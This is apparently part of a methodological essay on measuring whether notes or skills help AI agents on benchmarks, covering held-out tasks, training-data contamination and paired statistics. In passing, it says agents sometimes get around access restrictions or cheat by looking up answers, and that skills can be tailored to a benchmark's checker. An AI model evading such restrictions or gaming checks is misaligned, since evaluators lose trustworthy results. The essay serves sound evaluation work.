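People or agents who develop notes by practising on tasks need different tasks for the final test. How different these should be depends on the claim. Zhang and colleagues practised on altered versions of SkillsBench tasks, with new data and filenames, and tested on the originals. A skill that relied on a practice filename would fail because the file wouldn't be there. But the altered versions kept the same kind of checking program and form of output, so a skill could still be tailored to the checker.

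Claude Opus 4.6 passed 29.9% of attempts on 83 tasks without skills, 43.6% with human-written skills and 56.9% with skills the system generated. These results are good evidence that the system's skills transfer to new data for the same job, but much weaker evidence that they transfer to new jobs.

One task accidentally tested whether a skill would transfer to a different job. The task was to fill in a court form, but the skill was developed on a practice version that used a medical intake form. The skill told the agent to leave a field empty if the case description didn't mention it. That makes sense for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that the applicant must tick "no". The agent passed all four attempts without the skill and failed all five with it. Most of the technical advice still transferred, since 43 of the 47 individual checks passed.

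To measure expertise about forms in general, an evaluator would exclude whole kinds of form, such as every court form, from the practice material. In the library example, this would mean testing on files from software that the note's author had never used. *FreeEvolve* (2026) takes this approach further, tuning a skill in some test environments, freezing it and installing it in others. A skill tuned jointly on two benchmarks, τ³-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1, outperformed the untuned version on every reported measure.

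Splitting by family usually makes the measured gain smaller and less certain, because the notes fit the test cases less closely and there are fewer independent groups to test. Holding out single cases is enough for a company that fills in the same form every day.

### Using events after the training cutoff

Holding out test cases hides them from whoever writes the notes, but the model may still have seen them in training. To avoid this, an evaluator can use events that happened after the model's training data ends. The events should also be later than the material used to write the notes, or the writer may already know how they turned out.

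Xiao, Killian and colleagues did the first of these in a project run by Anthropic and the research programme MATS. They collected 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Between them, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts (51.1%), with up to eight attempts per contract. The researchers then looked only at contracts attacked after the models' training cutoffs, which they put at June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the others. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between them exploited 19 of these, or about 56%. On its own, Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after 1 June.

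The models did not do much worse on the later incidents, which suggests that memory of published attacks explains little of their success. But 19 successes at a 56% success rate implies only 34 incidents, and the Wilson interval runs from about 40% to 71%, so memory could still have a moderate effect. The later incidents may also have been easier for other reasons.

Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated takings. No answers had been published for the models to memorize. Nobody knows how many of the contracts were flawed, so a pass rate can't be calculated, but an evaluator could still compare how many flaws an agent finds with and without notes.

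These tests gave the agents no background notes. To measure the gain from notes, an evaluator could write them from incidents before the model's training cutoff, then test the agent on later incidents with and without the notes. The evaluator would need to update the test set regularly. GPT-5.4's training data runs to August 2025, so many of the incidents that were new to GPT-5 may not be new to GPT-5.4.

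Tasks need to be recent even when web access is switched off, because a model may have seen the answers in training. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, made this criticism of EVMbench, which blocked web access but drew mainly on public audits from 2024 and 2025. The best models' training data ran to mid or late 2025, so they had probably seen the audit reports. EVMbench includes a distinctive marker that lets developers filter its files out of future training data, but the original reports were already public.

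New tasks can also have wrong answers. OpenZeppelin examined the EVMbench audits dated after August 2025 and concluded that at least four flaws listed as serious can't be exploited. One depends on a calculation wrapping around below zero, which the contract's version of the programming language blocks automatically. OpenZeppelin has an interest in the matter because it is developing its own AI auditing tools, but its technical objections are specific enough to check. If a listed flaw is false, an agent can match it only by repeating the auditors' mistake, and notes based on the same audit would help it do so.

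### Blocking access to later records

Even a recent task is a poor test if the agent can look up what happened next. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent a local copy of the blockchain as it stood at a fixed point before the real attack. Each SkillsBench task has a setting for whether the agent may use the whole internet, a list of approved sites or no network. Zhang and colleagues intercepted every action the skill-writing agent tried to take outside its own folder, including attempts through links that disguised a file's location, so the agent could not reach the test tasks, their checking programs or the human-written skills.

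An evaluator can instead forbid lookups and check the records of each run afterwards. This is weaker than blocking access, because the check may miss a lookup and the evaluator has to discard any run in which the agent cheated. Checking is still worthwhile when access is blocked, since agents sometimes get around restrictions.

### EvoHunt: passing a playbook to weaker agents

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) combined several of these controls in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*. Their system, EvoHunt, starts with an empty playbook and develops it into a written procedure for finding security flaws in source code. One agent audits a project, another compares the findings with a published advisory describing a real flaw, and a third revises the playbook. The revisions are meant to record general lessons without including project names or details of the flaw.

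GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 each developed a playbook using 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025. Wang and colleagues then froze the playbooks and tested them on 371 advisories from January to April 2026. They also gave the playbooks to two smaller Qwen models. The table shows how many of the 371 flaws each agent identified.

| Agent's model | No playbook | GPT-5.4's playbook | GLM-5.1's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
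| GPT-5.4 | 6 (1.6%) | 23 (6.2%) | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 (9.7%) | not tested | 42 (11.3%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9 (2.4%) | 19 (5.1%) | 24 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 (1.1%) | 7 (1.9%) | 17 (4.6%) |

GLM-5.1's playbook nearly tripled one Qwen model's success rate and quadrupled the other's. These gains of 15 and 13 flaws are unlikely to be due to chance, though GLM-5.1's own improvement from 36 to 42 could be. The playbook contains many explicit instructions to keep searching and to check every class of flaw, which Wang and colleagues think helps weaker models that wouldn't plan such a search themselves.

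The tuning and test advisories were separate, and every test advisory was published after the last tuning one. However, 51 of the 201 test repositories also appeared in tuning. A playbook could therefore contain advice tailored to those projects, so the cleanest evidence would come from the other 150.

Memorization is a smaller concern for the Qwen models, whose training data ends in April 2025. GLM-5.1's training data runs to January 2026, so it may have been trained on information about a few of the test flaws before it wrote its playbook. Some flaws may also have been discussed publicly before their advisories appeared.

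The Qwen models also received a set of instructions that the system had tuned to each model on the earlier cases. The totals in the table are for the playbook and these instructions together, so some of the gain may come from advice about using the playbook. The playbook alone might have transferred less well, though this isn't a leak. Wang and colleagues developed each playbook only once, and another run might have produced a better or worse one.

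### Skill∞: tuned skills against human-written ones

In October 2026, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, reported that automatically optimized skills had overtaken human-written ones on the same 83 SkillsBench tasks. In their system, an agent studies failed attempts and rewrites the skill, following a second document called a meta-skill. The agent also uses this process to improve the meta-skill itself. With GPT-6 Luna in Codex, the pass rates were:

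| Skills available | Pass rate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | – |
| Human-written | 56.4% | 10.9 |
| Optimized with the original meta-skill | 55.9% | 10.4 |
| Optimized with the improved meta-skill | 60.7% | 15.2 |

The optimized skills also scored higher by 5.3 points with another model and by 3.6 points in another harness. But in cybersecurity they reached 51.4%, the same as with no skills, while human-written skills reached 68.6%.

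Tao and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' practice tasks and tuned a separate skill for each of the 83 tasks, so the tests used new data but the same kinds of task. The optimizing agent could also read the checking programs and reference solutions for the practice tasks. On a task about exporting the parts of a 3D scene, the agent learned from the reference material how to assign each part to a group and which coordinates to use, and put both into a script. The starting skill had failed every test attempt, and the new one passed all five.

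That script is closer to the note about loans.csv than to the general note. SkillsBench's human authors were not supposed to tailor their skills to the test. The 4.3-point lead therefore shows that skills tuned to a particular job can work better for that job than more general guides. It doesn't show that the system has more knowledge than the human authors, or that its skills would do better on unfamiliar tasks.

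Access to practice answers isn't enough to produce good skills, though. Zhang and colleagues gave the same practice material to a system based on Anthropic's standard skill-writing tool, and its skills scored 33.9%, compared with 56.9% for those from their own system.

The separation is less clear for the meta-skill. Tao and colleagues improved it on tasks from several fields but do not list them, and the 3D scene task appears to be both one of these and one of the 83 test tasks. Improving the meta-skill raised the average by 4.8 points. Going from no passes to all passes on one task would add only 1.2, so one task can't account for the gain, but an overlap of four or more could. Publishing the list and recalculating the average without the overlapping tasks would show whether overlap explains the gain.

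Contamination is also possible, because SkillsBench has been public since February 2026. Human-written skills added 13.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in Zhang and colleagues' tests but 10.9 for GPT-6 Luna, which started from a much higher baseline. The normalized gain was about 20% for both. This pattern would be expected if GPT-6 Luna remembered some of the answers, but a more capable model could also produce it without remembering any.

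## Comparing runs with and without the knowledge

Even when the notes contain no answers, the measured gain can be misleading if the runs with and without them also differ in some other way. The evaluator therefore has to settle everything else first and then change only the notes.

### Fixing everything except the notes

The evaluator should choose the tasks, configuration, budget, number of runs per task and success test before seeing any results, because a later choice can favour one condition. Each task then gets the same number of runs with and without the notes, and every run starts from a fresh copy of the task. Alternating between the two conditions also helps, so that a change in the model provider's service affects both.

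Xu and Wu, who tested several ways of wording the same skills, were unusually strict about this. Before the runs, they recorded digital fingerprints of 898 files, including the instructions, tests and reference solutions, and at the end they checked that none had changed.

The evaluator also needs a rule for runs that go wrong. An outage at the model provider has nothing to do with the notes, so it is fair to repeat the run. But if an agent runs out of time, long notes may be the reason, and dropping the run would hide that drawback. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), which tests skills drawn from records of earlier runs, counts runs that hit a limit or end in an agent error as ordinary attempts, but not runs that end in a system error. It also counts runs in which the agent never opened a skill.

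### The average effect and the normalized gain

Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability that the agent passes task *x* without the notes, and *p*₁(*x*) the probability that it passes with them. Over *N* tasks:

average effect = (1/*N*) × Σ [*p*₁(*x*) − *p*₀(*x*)]

Zhang (2026) calls this average the total effect in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of research on agents' tools and skills. The evaluator estimates each of the two probabilities from the share of runs that pass. If every task has the same number of runs, the estimated average effect equals the gain. The normalized gain is (*P*₁ − *P*₀) / (1 − *P*₀), where *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the average pass rates over all tasks without and with the knowledge.

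Li and colleagues took this measure from Richard Hake's 1998 survey of introductory physics courses, whose classes started from different levels. It can rank configurations differently from the gain in points, as four of their SkillsBench results show:

| Configuration | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
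| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 in OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |

GLM 5.1 had the largest gain in points of all 18 configurations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest normalized gain. MiniMax gained one point more than GPT-5.5, yet the skills removed a third of GPT-5.5's failures and only a fifth of MiniMax's. The gain in points is more useful for estimating how many more tasks will get done, while the normalized gain is more useful for comparing how well the same skills fix the failures of agents that start at different levels.

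The normalized gain becomes unstable when the baseline score is close to 100%. If an agent starts at 95%, a chance rise of two points is a normalized gain of 40%. Losses are magnified too, so a fall from 90% to 80% gives −100%. For a single task that the agent always passes at baseline, the formula divides by zero, so evaluators should average over tasks before dividing.

### Runs in which the agent opened the notes

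An agent usually opens its notes in some runs and ignores them in others. A difference between the two groups may not be due to the notes, because the agent chose when to open them and may have done so mainly on easy tasks or mainly on hard ones.

Comparing a model's results on problems where it retrieved a skill with its results on the rest can give a badly misleading estimate of how much the skills help. *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) tested 17 models on the same short programming problems with and without a tool for searching nine coding skills. On one sample of 80 problems, DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate was 31.6 points higher on problems where it retrieved a skill than on the rest. But its pass rate on those same problems was 9.1 points lower than it had been without the tool. The model had evidently searched for skills on problems it found easier. Qwen3-8B's pass rate was 26.4 points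 lower on problems where it retrieved a skill than on the rest, although access to skills lowered its pass rate on those problems by only 1.5 points.

Comparing the same problems with and without the tool removes differences in difficulty between problems. It doesn't remove the bias from keeping only runs in which the agent used the tool, which Zhang illustrates with a fair coin. Suppose that every task is equally hard, the agent passes half the time, and the notes have no effect, but the agent opens them only in runs that are going to succeed. An evaluator who keeps only the runs in which the agent opened the notes sees a pass rate of 100%. Separate runs of the same tasks without notes pass 50% of the time, so the notes appear to raise the pass rate by 50 percentage points.

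In practice, an agent might open a checklist only once it has a finished draft to check. Runs that get that far are already more likely to pass, so the checklist would look more helpful than it is. If an agent consults its notes only when stuck, useful notes would look harmful.

The bias in the example would disappear if the runs with and without notes depended on the same coin flip. Cho and Park started both runs from the same random seed, but only one of the two prompts described the search tool. Nobody knows how similar the paired runs were, so some of DeepSeek's 9.1-point loss may be due to when it chose to search. Cho and Park say that their measure depends on the protocol.

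The safest main result includes every run, whether or not the agent opened the notes. If it opened them on a share *π* of the tasks, then:

average effect = *π* × (difference where it opened them) + (1 − *π*) × (difference where it did not)

Suppose an agent opens the notes on 40% of tasks and scores 10 points higher on those, but 5 points lower on the rest. The average effect is only 1 point. Cho and Park object that this average dilutes the effect of using a skill. It does, but a company that installs the notes will get the average effect.

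Results with and without the notes can differ even on tasks where the agent did not open them, because agents often see a skill's title and description anyway. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, studied 81 cases in which an agent answered a question about financial documents correctly without skills but incorrectly with them. In 14 of these, the agent had opened no skill, and the records suggested that the descriptions alone had influenced it. This evidence is only suggestive, because they ran each condition once and did not test descriptions alone.

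To measure the effect of opening the notes, the evaluator has to control whether the agent receives them. When the agent requests the notes, the evaluator can copy the run, then continue one copy with the notes and the other without. Both copies need the same remaining budget and the same descriptions in view. Repeating this over many tasks would estimate how much reading the notes improves performance when the agent requests them.

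### Extra computation

Notes also change how much computation the agent uses. The harness typically sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step, so a long document adds to the input each time. Notes can also lead the agent to do more checking, or save it work by supplying a ready-made script.

An evaluator can therefore measure two different effects. The deployment effect is the gain from installing the notes as people would really use them, including any extra computing. The equal-budget effect is the gain when both agents have the same cap *B* on total computing, which must also cover reading the notes:

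equal-budget effect = (1/*N*) × Σ [*p*₁(*x*, *B*) − *p*₀(*x*, *B*)]

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tried to estimate the second effect for agents that work on websites. They tested three methods that write notes from earlier tasks as the agent works. Agent Workflow Memory records procedures in plain language, Agent Skill Induction writes small programs, and ReasoningBank collects lessons from successes and failures. The researchers compared agents using these methods, limited to 10 steps per task, with a plain agent allowed 15.

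These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash on 655 tasks across four simulated websites, with three runs per task. The averages for the plain agents weight each website by its number of tasks.

| Agent | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 steps | 41.4% | 72,700 |
| Plain, 15 steps | 45.4% | 82,700 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, 10 steps | 39.3% | 99,300 |
| Agent Skill Induction, 10 steps | 41.0% | 107,300 |
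| ReasoningBank, 10 steps | 39.3% | 82,600 |

The plain agent with 15 steps used almost exactly as many tokens as ReasoningBank and succeeded 6.1 points more often. The plain agent with 10 steps did at least as well as all three methods, so in this case the notes didn't help, even before counting the tokens they used. With GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen 3.6-27B, a plain agent with 15 steps, which also removed duplicated text from web pages to save tokens, again had the highest average, by 3.7 and 2.0 points.

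On one of the four websites, a discussion forum, Agent Workflow Memory succeeded on 47.5% of tasks with 10 steps, compared with 45.3% for the plain agent. The memory also increased token use from 75,200 to 87,200 per task. With 15 steps, the plain agent reached the same 47.5% using 77,700 tokens per task. The 2.2-point gain from the memory could be chance, but even if it is real, giving the plain agent more steps produced the same gain with fewer tokens.

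The agent used most of the additional tokens on rereading. On the shopping site, writing and retrieving the workflows took about 6,300 tokens per task, while the agent's own prompts took about 64,100. The plain agent with 10 steps used 48,000 tokens in total.

Exact matching is difficult, as Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent's choices determine how many tokens it uses. A limit on steps only roughly limits tokens. Their result also doesn't carry over directly to a handbook written in advance, because the effort of writing it is spread over every later use. A company that uses a handbook ten thousand times can almost ignore the effort of writing it, but not the tokens used to read it each time.

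Good notes don't always make an agent use more tokens. In the finance tests by Bek and colleagues, human-written skills lowered the average from 38,783 to 35,378 tokens per task, although the median rose from 19,952 to 22,546. Agents that had to write their own skills used 63,606 tokens on average and scored about the same as agents with none. The calculation tools supplied with the human-written skills may explain some of the drop in the average.

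A company deciding whether to install a handbook needs to know the deployment effect and the price. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do with a set of notes also needs the deployment effect, because the attacker won't limit the agent's computing to make the comparison fair. Zhang stresses that extra computing is part of the notes' effect in such a comparison, so unequal computing budgets don't invalidate it. However, the result isn't evidence that notes are an efficient use of computing.

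The equal-budget effect helps an evaluator choose between supplying notes and spending the same money on alternatives such as more steps or repeated attempts. It also helps separate knowledge from effort, since extra attempts can help nearly as much as hints, as they did in AgentCyberRange. Ideally, an evaluator would measure runs with and without notes at several budgets. If the advantage from notes disappears at larger budgets, that suggests the notes mainly saved work.

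### Gains, losses and apparent harm

When an agent attempts each task once with notes and once without, some tasks succeed only with the notes (improvements) and others succeed only without them (losses). The gain is the number of improvements minus the number of losses, divided by the number of tasks. Reporting both counts is more informative than reporting the gain alone, because a gain of 5 percentage points on 100 tasks could come from 5 improvements and no losses or from 25 improvements and 20 losses.

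In 18 comparisons covering three configurations, two sets of office tasks and three skill libraries, Tank and Nama counted 553 improvements and 324 losses. They concluded that the losses cancelled 59% of the improvements. The arithmetic is correct, but many of the losses may be due to chance rather than harm from the skills.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task, with or without notes. If it tries the task once each way, there is a 25% chance that it will pass without notes and fail with them, an apparent loss. In general, the chance of an apparent loss on task *x* is *p*₀(*x*) × (1 − *p*₁(*x*)), where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of passing without and with notes. This is above zero whenever the result is uncertain in both conditions.

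Even with three runs per condition, chance can make the notes appear harmful. Zhang calculates what happens when every task has a 50% pass rate both with and without the notes. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the two conditions produce the same number of successes with probability (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)/64, or 20/64. Each condition is equally likely to do better in the remaining 44/64, so the notes appear to make 22/64 of the tasks worse, about 34%, though they have no effect on any of them. Adding more tasks makes the estimate of this 34% more precise but doesn't reduce it.

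Real agents are usually more consistent than a coin flip, so they should produce fewer false losses. Hajimiri and colleagues' repeated runs allow a rough estimate. On the shopping site, their plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in at least one of three runs on 54.0% of the tasks and in all three on 42.3%, so about 12% of the tasks had mixed results. If you picked two of the three runs at random and labelled one "without notes" and the other "with notes", 3.9% of all tasks would show a loss on average. For GPT-5.4-mini the figure is 6.2%.

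Tank and Nama's 324 losses are 7.4% of their 4,374 paired results. Their tasks and models were different, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other, but a large part of the losses could come from agents' ordinary inconsistency. When the notes have no effect, chance adds equally to improvements and losses, so the net improvement of 229 is more reliable than the count of losses.

An evaluator can find how many losses to expect from chance by running the baseline twice and counting the losses between the two sets of results, but this doesn't show which tasks the notes harmed. To identify those tasks, Zhang recommends calculating an interval for the notes' effect on each task, wide enough to allow for the number of tasks. The evaluator then reports the share of tasks that the notes almost certainly made worse and the share that they may have made worse. Zhang found no study that had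 reported either share.

### A significance test on 20 paired tasks

Park and Gleason published only totals for their 20 smart contract cases, of which the agent solved 2 without notes and 14 with them. A paired test therefore needs an assumption about which cases changed. The natural assumption is that the agent with notes still solved the 2 cases it had solved without them.

| | Solved with notes | Failed with notes |
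|---|---|---|
| **Solved without notes** | 2 | 0 |
| **Failed without notes** | 12 | 6 |

The exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. Here there are 12 improvements and no losses. If the notes made no difference, each change would be as likely to be a loss as an improvement, like the toss of a coin. The probability that all 12 go the same way is:

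*p* = 2 × (1/2)¹² = 2/4,096 ≈ 0.0005

Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about once in 2,000 experiments. The conclusion barely depends on the assumption. If the agent had lost both of the first 2 cases, the result would have been 14 improvements and 2 losses, and *p* would still be about 0.004. The test addresses only chance, not the overlap between the notes and the test cases.

A larger net gain isn't always stronger evidence. In one of Tank and Nama's comparisons, skills improved results on 10 of 94 tasks and worsened them on 2 (*p* = 0.039). In another comparison on the same tasks, skills improved results on 15 and worsened them on 6. The net gain was larger, 9 tasks instead of 8, but *p* was 0.078 because the changes were less one-sided.

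Running many tests also makes a false positive more likely. Five of Tank and Nama's 18 comparisons had a *p* below the usual threshold of 0.05. After they divided the threshold by 18 to allow for the number of tests, only three were still below it, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheet tasks.

The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the size of the gain. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for paired tests. For pass-or-fail tasks with one run per condition, it is equivalent to:

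*N* ≈ 7.85 × (*a* + *b* − *d*²) / *d*²

Here *a* is the share of tasks that improve, *b* is the share that get worse, and *d* = *a* − *b* is the gain. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 0.05 significance threshold. If 10% of tasks get worse, it takes about 70 tasks to detect a gain of 20 points, about 230 to detect 10 points, and about 780 to detect 5 points. A set of 20 tasks can detect a gain as large as Park and Gleason's but is nearly useless for detecting the gains of a few points that repository guides might bring.

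Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed, because two conditions tend to succeed on the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones, and pairing removes that shared variation. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the required number of tasks was typically about twice as large when calculated with a formula for unpaired comparisons.

### What three to five runs can show

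A pass rate varies partly because of which tasks the evaluator chose and partly because the agent behaves differently on each run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data variance and prediction variance, which add up to the total variance. Running each task more times reduces only the prediction variance, while adding tasks reduces both.

An agent's score can vary considerably between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the model's output. If an evaluator ran each condition only once, notes that had no effect could easily appear to add 3 points.

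Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for testing more tasks, and evaluators should not count repeated runs as independent samples. In Xu and Wu's experiment, GPT-5.5 gained 36.0 points, based on 150 attempts in each condition but only 30 tasks. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 25 to 47 points. Xu and Wu instead averaged the five runs for each task and treated the tasks as the sample, which gave an interval from 20.7 to 52.0 points, about 40% wider.

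For any single task, a few runs show very little. An agent that passes three out of three attempts could, by the Wilson formula, have a true pass rate as low as 44%. Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate sets of runs, gives these results for some apparent improvements on one task:

| Without notes | With notes | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.21 |
| 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.048 |
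| 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.008 |

With three runs per condition, even a change from always failing to always passing does not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With five, the agent must gain at least four successes. Tian and colleagues' product-cost task, where the agent went from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5, is one of the few cases where five runs are enough. The usual threshold is also too lenient when someone picks the largest change out of 87 tasks. Detecting a rise in success rate from 40% to 60% on a single task would take about 95 runs per condition.

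Variation between runs also affects rankings of agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents by the quality of their predictions on unseen data. With three runs of each combination of agent and model, the weaker combination came out ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible draws. Detecting the widest gap between two agents using the same model would have taken about 66 runs of each.

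To estimate the average effect of the notes, an evaluator with a fixed number of runs should usually spread them over more tasks. A claim about one task, or about which tasks the notes harm, requires running those tasks many times.

### What to report

Zhang's review ends with a checklist for studies of tools and skills. For a comparison with and without supplied knowledge, a reader needs at least:

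- the tasks and how the evaluator chose them, the exact configuration, the success test, and the number of runs per task in each condition
- both pass rates, the gain with an interval calculated over tasks, and the normalized gain
- the share of runs in which the agent opened the notes, with all runs included in the main result
- the numbers of improvements and losses, and how many losses appear between two identical sets of baseline runs
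- tokens and time in each condition, plus a comparison at equal budget if the study claims that the notes are efficient
- the treatment of timeouts, refusals and technical failures

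## Testing whether the model already had the knowledge

A careful comparison can show that notes raised the pass rate, but not whether they contained knowledge the model lacked. For example, the SkillsBench skill for the flood-risk task named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which was probably in the models' training data. An evaluator can test whether the models could have recalled it by questioning them directly or by changing what the agent receives.

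| What the evaluator supplies | If the result is good | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the facts, outside the task | The model has the facts, so the notes may only have reminded it | The facts are missing or hard to recall |
| A reminder that contains no facts | The agent had what it needed but wasn't using it | Another reminder might still work |
| Time for the agent to write its own notes | The agent had the knowledge or could work it out | The knowledge may be missing, or the agent wrote or used its notes badly |
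| Irrelevant notes of the same length | Some of the gain came from having notes at all | The gain came from the content of the real notes |
| False notes | The agent ignored the notes or corrected them | The content of the notes matters |
| Facts invented for the test | The agent can use knowledge it lacked | The agent can't apply the facts in this configuration |

Most of these tests are better at showing that a model had some knowledge than at showing that it didn't.

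### Asking the model and reminding the agent

To quiz the model, the evaluator turns each fact in the notes into a question and asks it in a fresh conversation, without tools or notes. On the flood task, one question might be which distribution American government hydrologists fit to yearly flood peaks. If the model answers correctly, the skill's central fact wasn't new to it, and the agent may have failed only because nothing in the task prompted it to recall that fact.

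A model can fail a single question about a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues distinguished the facts a model has stored from those it can recall, collecting eight answers to each question and requiring more than half to be correct. The strongest models had stored obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 points worse. Specialist notes contain many obscure facts, so a quiz on them will tend to understate what the model has stored. Models also struggled with reversed questions, which give the usual answer and ask for the usual subject, but they recognised the right answer in multiple-choice versions as well as they did for ordinary questions. A good quiz therefore asks in both directions, includes some multiple-choice questions and allows for lucky guesses on them.

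The evaluator must also decide whether the model may reason before it answers. Reasoning helps the model recall facts, but it can also let the model work out a fact it never stored, so Calderon and colleagues tested storage without it. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the agent needed the notes, the quiz should allow reasoning, because the agent can also reason during the task. The quiz should be separate from the task, because a question about flood distributions gives the agent a hint.

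A reminder tests whether the agent will use knowledge it already has. For example, "Before you choose a method, consider how specialists in this field do it" contains no hydrology, whereas "Use Log-Pearson Type III" names the method. "Use the standard federal method" is harder to classify because it reveals that a standard exists and applies to the task.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts a model as having an ability if it shows the ability under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the ability. For translating single words from French, a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary isn't. By the same rule, a reminder that would help someone who knew nothing about the subject isn't reasonable, because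 it supplies knowledge much as the dictionary does.

### Letting the agent write its own notes

Writing notes before starting a task makes an agent state what it knows. If its pass rate then rises, it improved without being given new information. GPT-5.1 improved this way on CL-bench, where it first listed the rules in a text it already had.

Li and colleagues tried something similar in SkillsBench and got the opposite result. In a first session, an agent with Anthropic's skill-writing tool studied each task and wrote reusable skills for it, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

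| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Something other than missing knowledge must have caused these losses of 8.1 to 11.5 points. If the models lacked the knowledge in the human-written skills, that would at most explain why the self-written skills didn't help, not why the agents did worse with them than without any skills.

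Li and colleagues read a small number of runs, chosen mainly for their extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned the skills, so those runs provide no evidence about whether the skills contained the right knowledge. In Claude Code, the session for writing the skills and the session for doing the task shared one run, so writing the skills could use up the time for the task. Claude showed that it could convert a 3D scene into another file format by producing a correct conversion while preparing its skill for that task. It left the result in a temporary folder, as its instructions required, and the run ended before the second session had produced anything.

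In another case, knowledge was part of the problem. The task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. Claude's skill stated confidently that the coordinates were in millimetres, an assumption the human-written skill warns against. The agent trusted Claude's skill and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000, although it did everything else correctly. This failure is debatable, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checking program to also accept answers based on millimetres.

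The successes are also hard to interpret, because the agent could inspect the task's files while it wrote its notes. The notes therefore mixed what it already knew with what it had just discovered. Inspecting the files let Claude write an answer key for the visually unstable web application.

A better test of prior knowledge would have the agent write its notes from only a description of the type of task, without the files. Writing the notes would have its own budget, and the evaluator would paste them into the agent's instructions so that it couldn't overlook them. A second group of agents would get the human-written skills in the same way. If that group still did better, the evaluator could check which facts in the human-written skills were missing from the agent's notes, and then quiz the model on those facts.

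### Irrelevant and false notes

Irrelevant notes work like a placebo. They should match the real notes in length and layout but cover another subject, such as tax returns for an agent that is analysing floods. Li and colleagues suggest random text, irrelevant text and plain reference documents as controls for future versions of SkillsBench. Any gain from irrelevant notes comes from the presence of a document, perhaps because the agent plans more carefully when it has something to consult. Irrelevant notes can also hurt performance, since the agent uses time and tokens to read material that doesn't help. The real notes would then show a larger gain over irrelevant notes than over no notes, so evaluators should report both.

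False notes are a stricter control because they keep the subject and layout and change only the facts. Tian and colleagues used this control on the product-cost task, where Claude Opus 4.8 failed every attempt when given the false house rules.

The agent also failed all five attempts without any document, so its pass rate couldn't fall, and the experiment couldn't show whether the false rules did any harm. The wrong answers would have been more informative than the pass rate. In the simple fan example, the false overhead of 15% gives $100 × 1.15 × 1.15, or $132.25, while common practice gives $112. An agent that answers $132.25 has followed the false note, and one that answers $112 has ignored it.

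Giving the agent a false note can also reveal prior knowledge when the fact is public. Suppose the flood skill recommended the normal distribution, and the agent replied that government hydrologists use Log-Pearson Type III and switched to it. The agent must have already known that fact. If it instead followed the false note, it might not have known the fact, or it might have known it and deferred to its instructions.

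### Facts invented for the test

The surest way to know a model lacks a fact is to make the fact up. Tian and colleagues built most of their tasks around "convention gates", arbitrary choices among several defensible rules. One gate requires a calculation to use a baseline of 235 instead of the more natural 240. The instructions tell the agent to follow common practice if it finds no house rules, so an agent without the notes still submits an answer.

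The instructions were identical to the last character with and without the notes, and programs checked every result. Each of the 15 tasks had five runs per condition. The overall rise from 0 to 51 passes in 75 attempts (68%) conceals three different patterns:

| Passes with the notes | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 8 |
| 2 to 4 of 5 | 4 |
| 0 of 5 | 3 |

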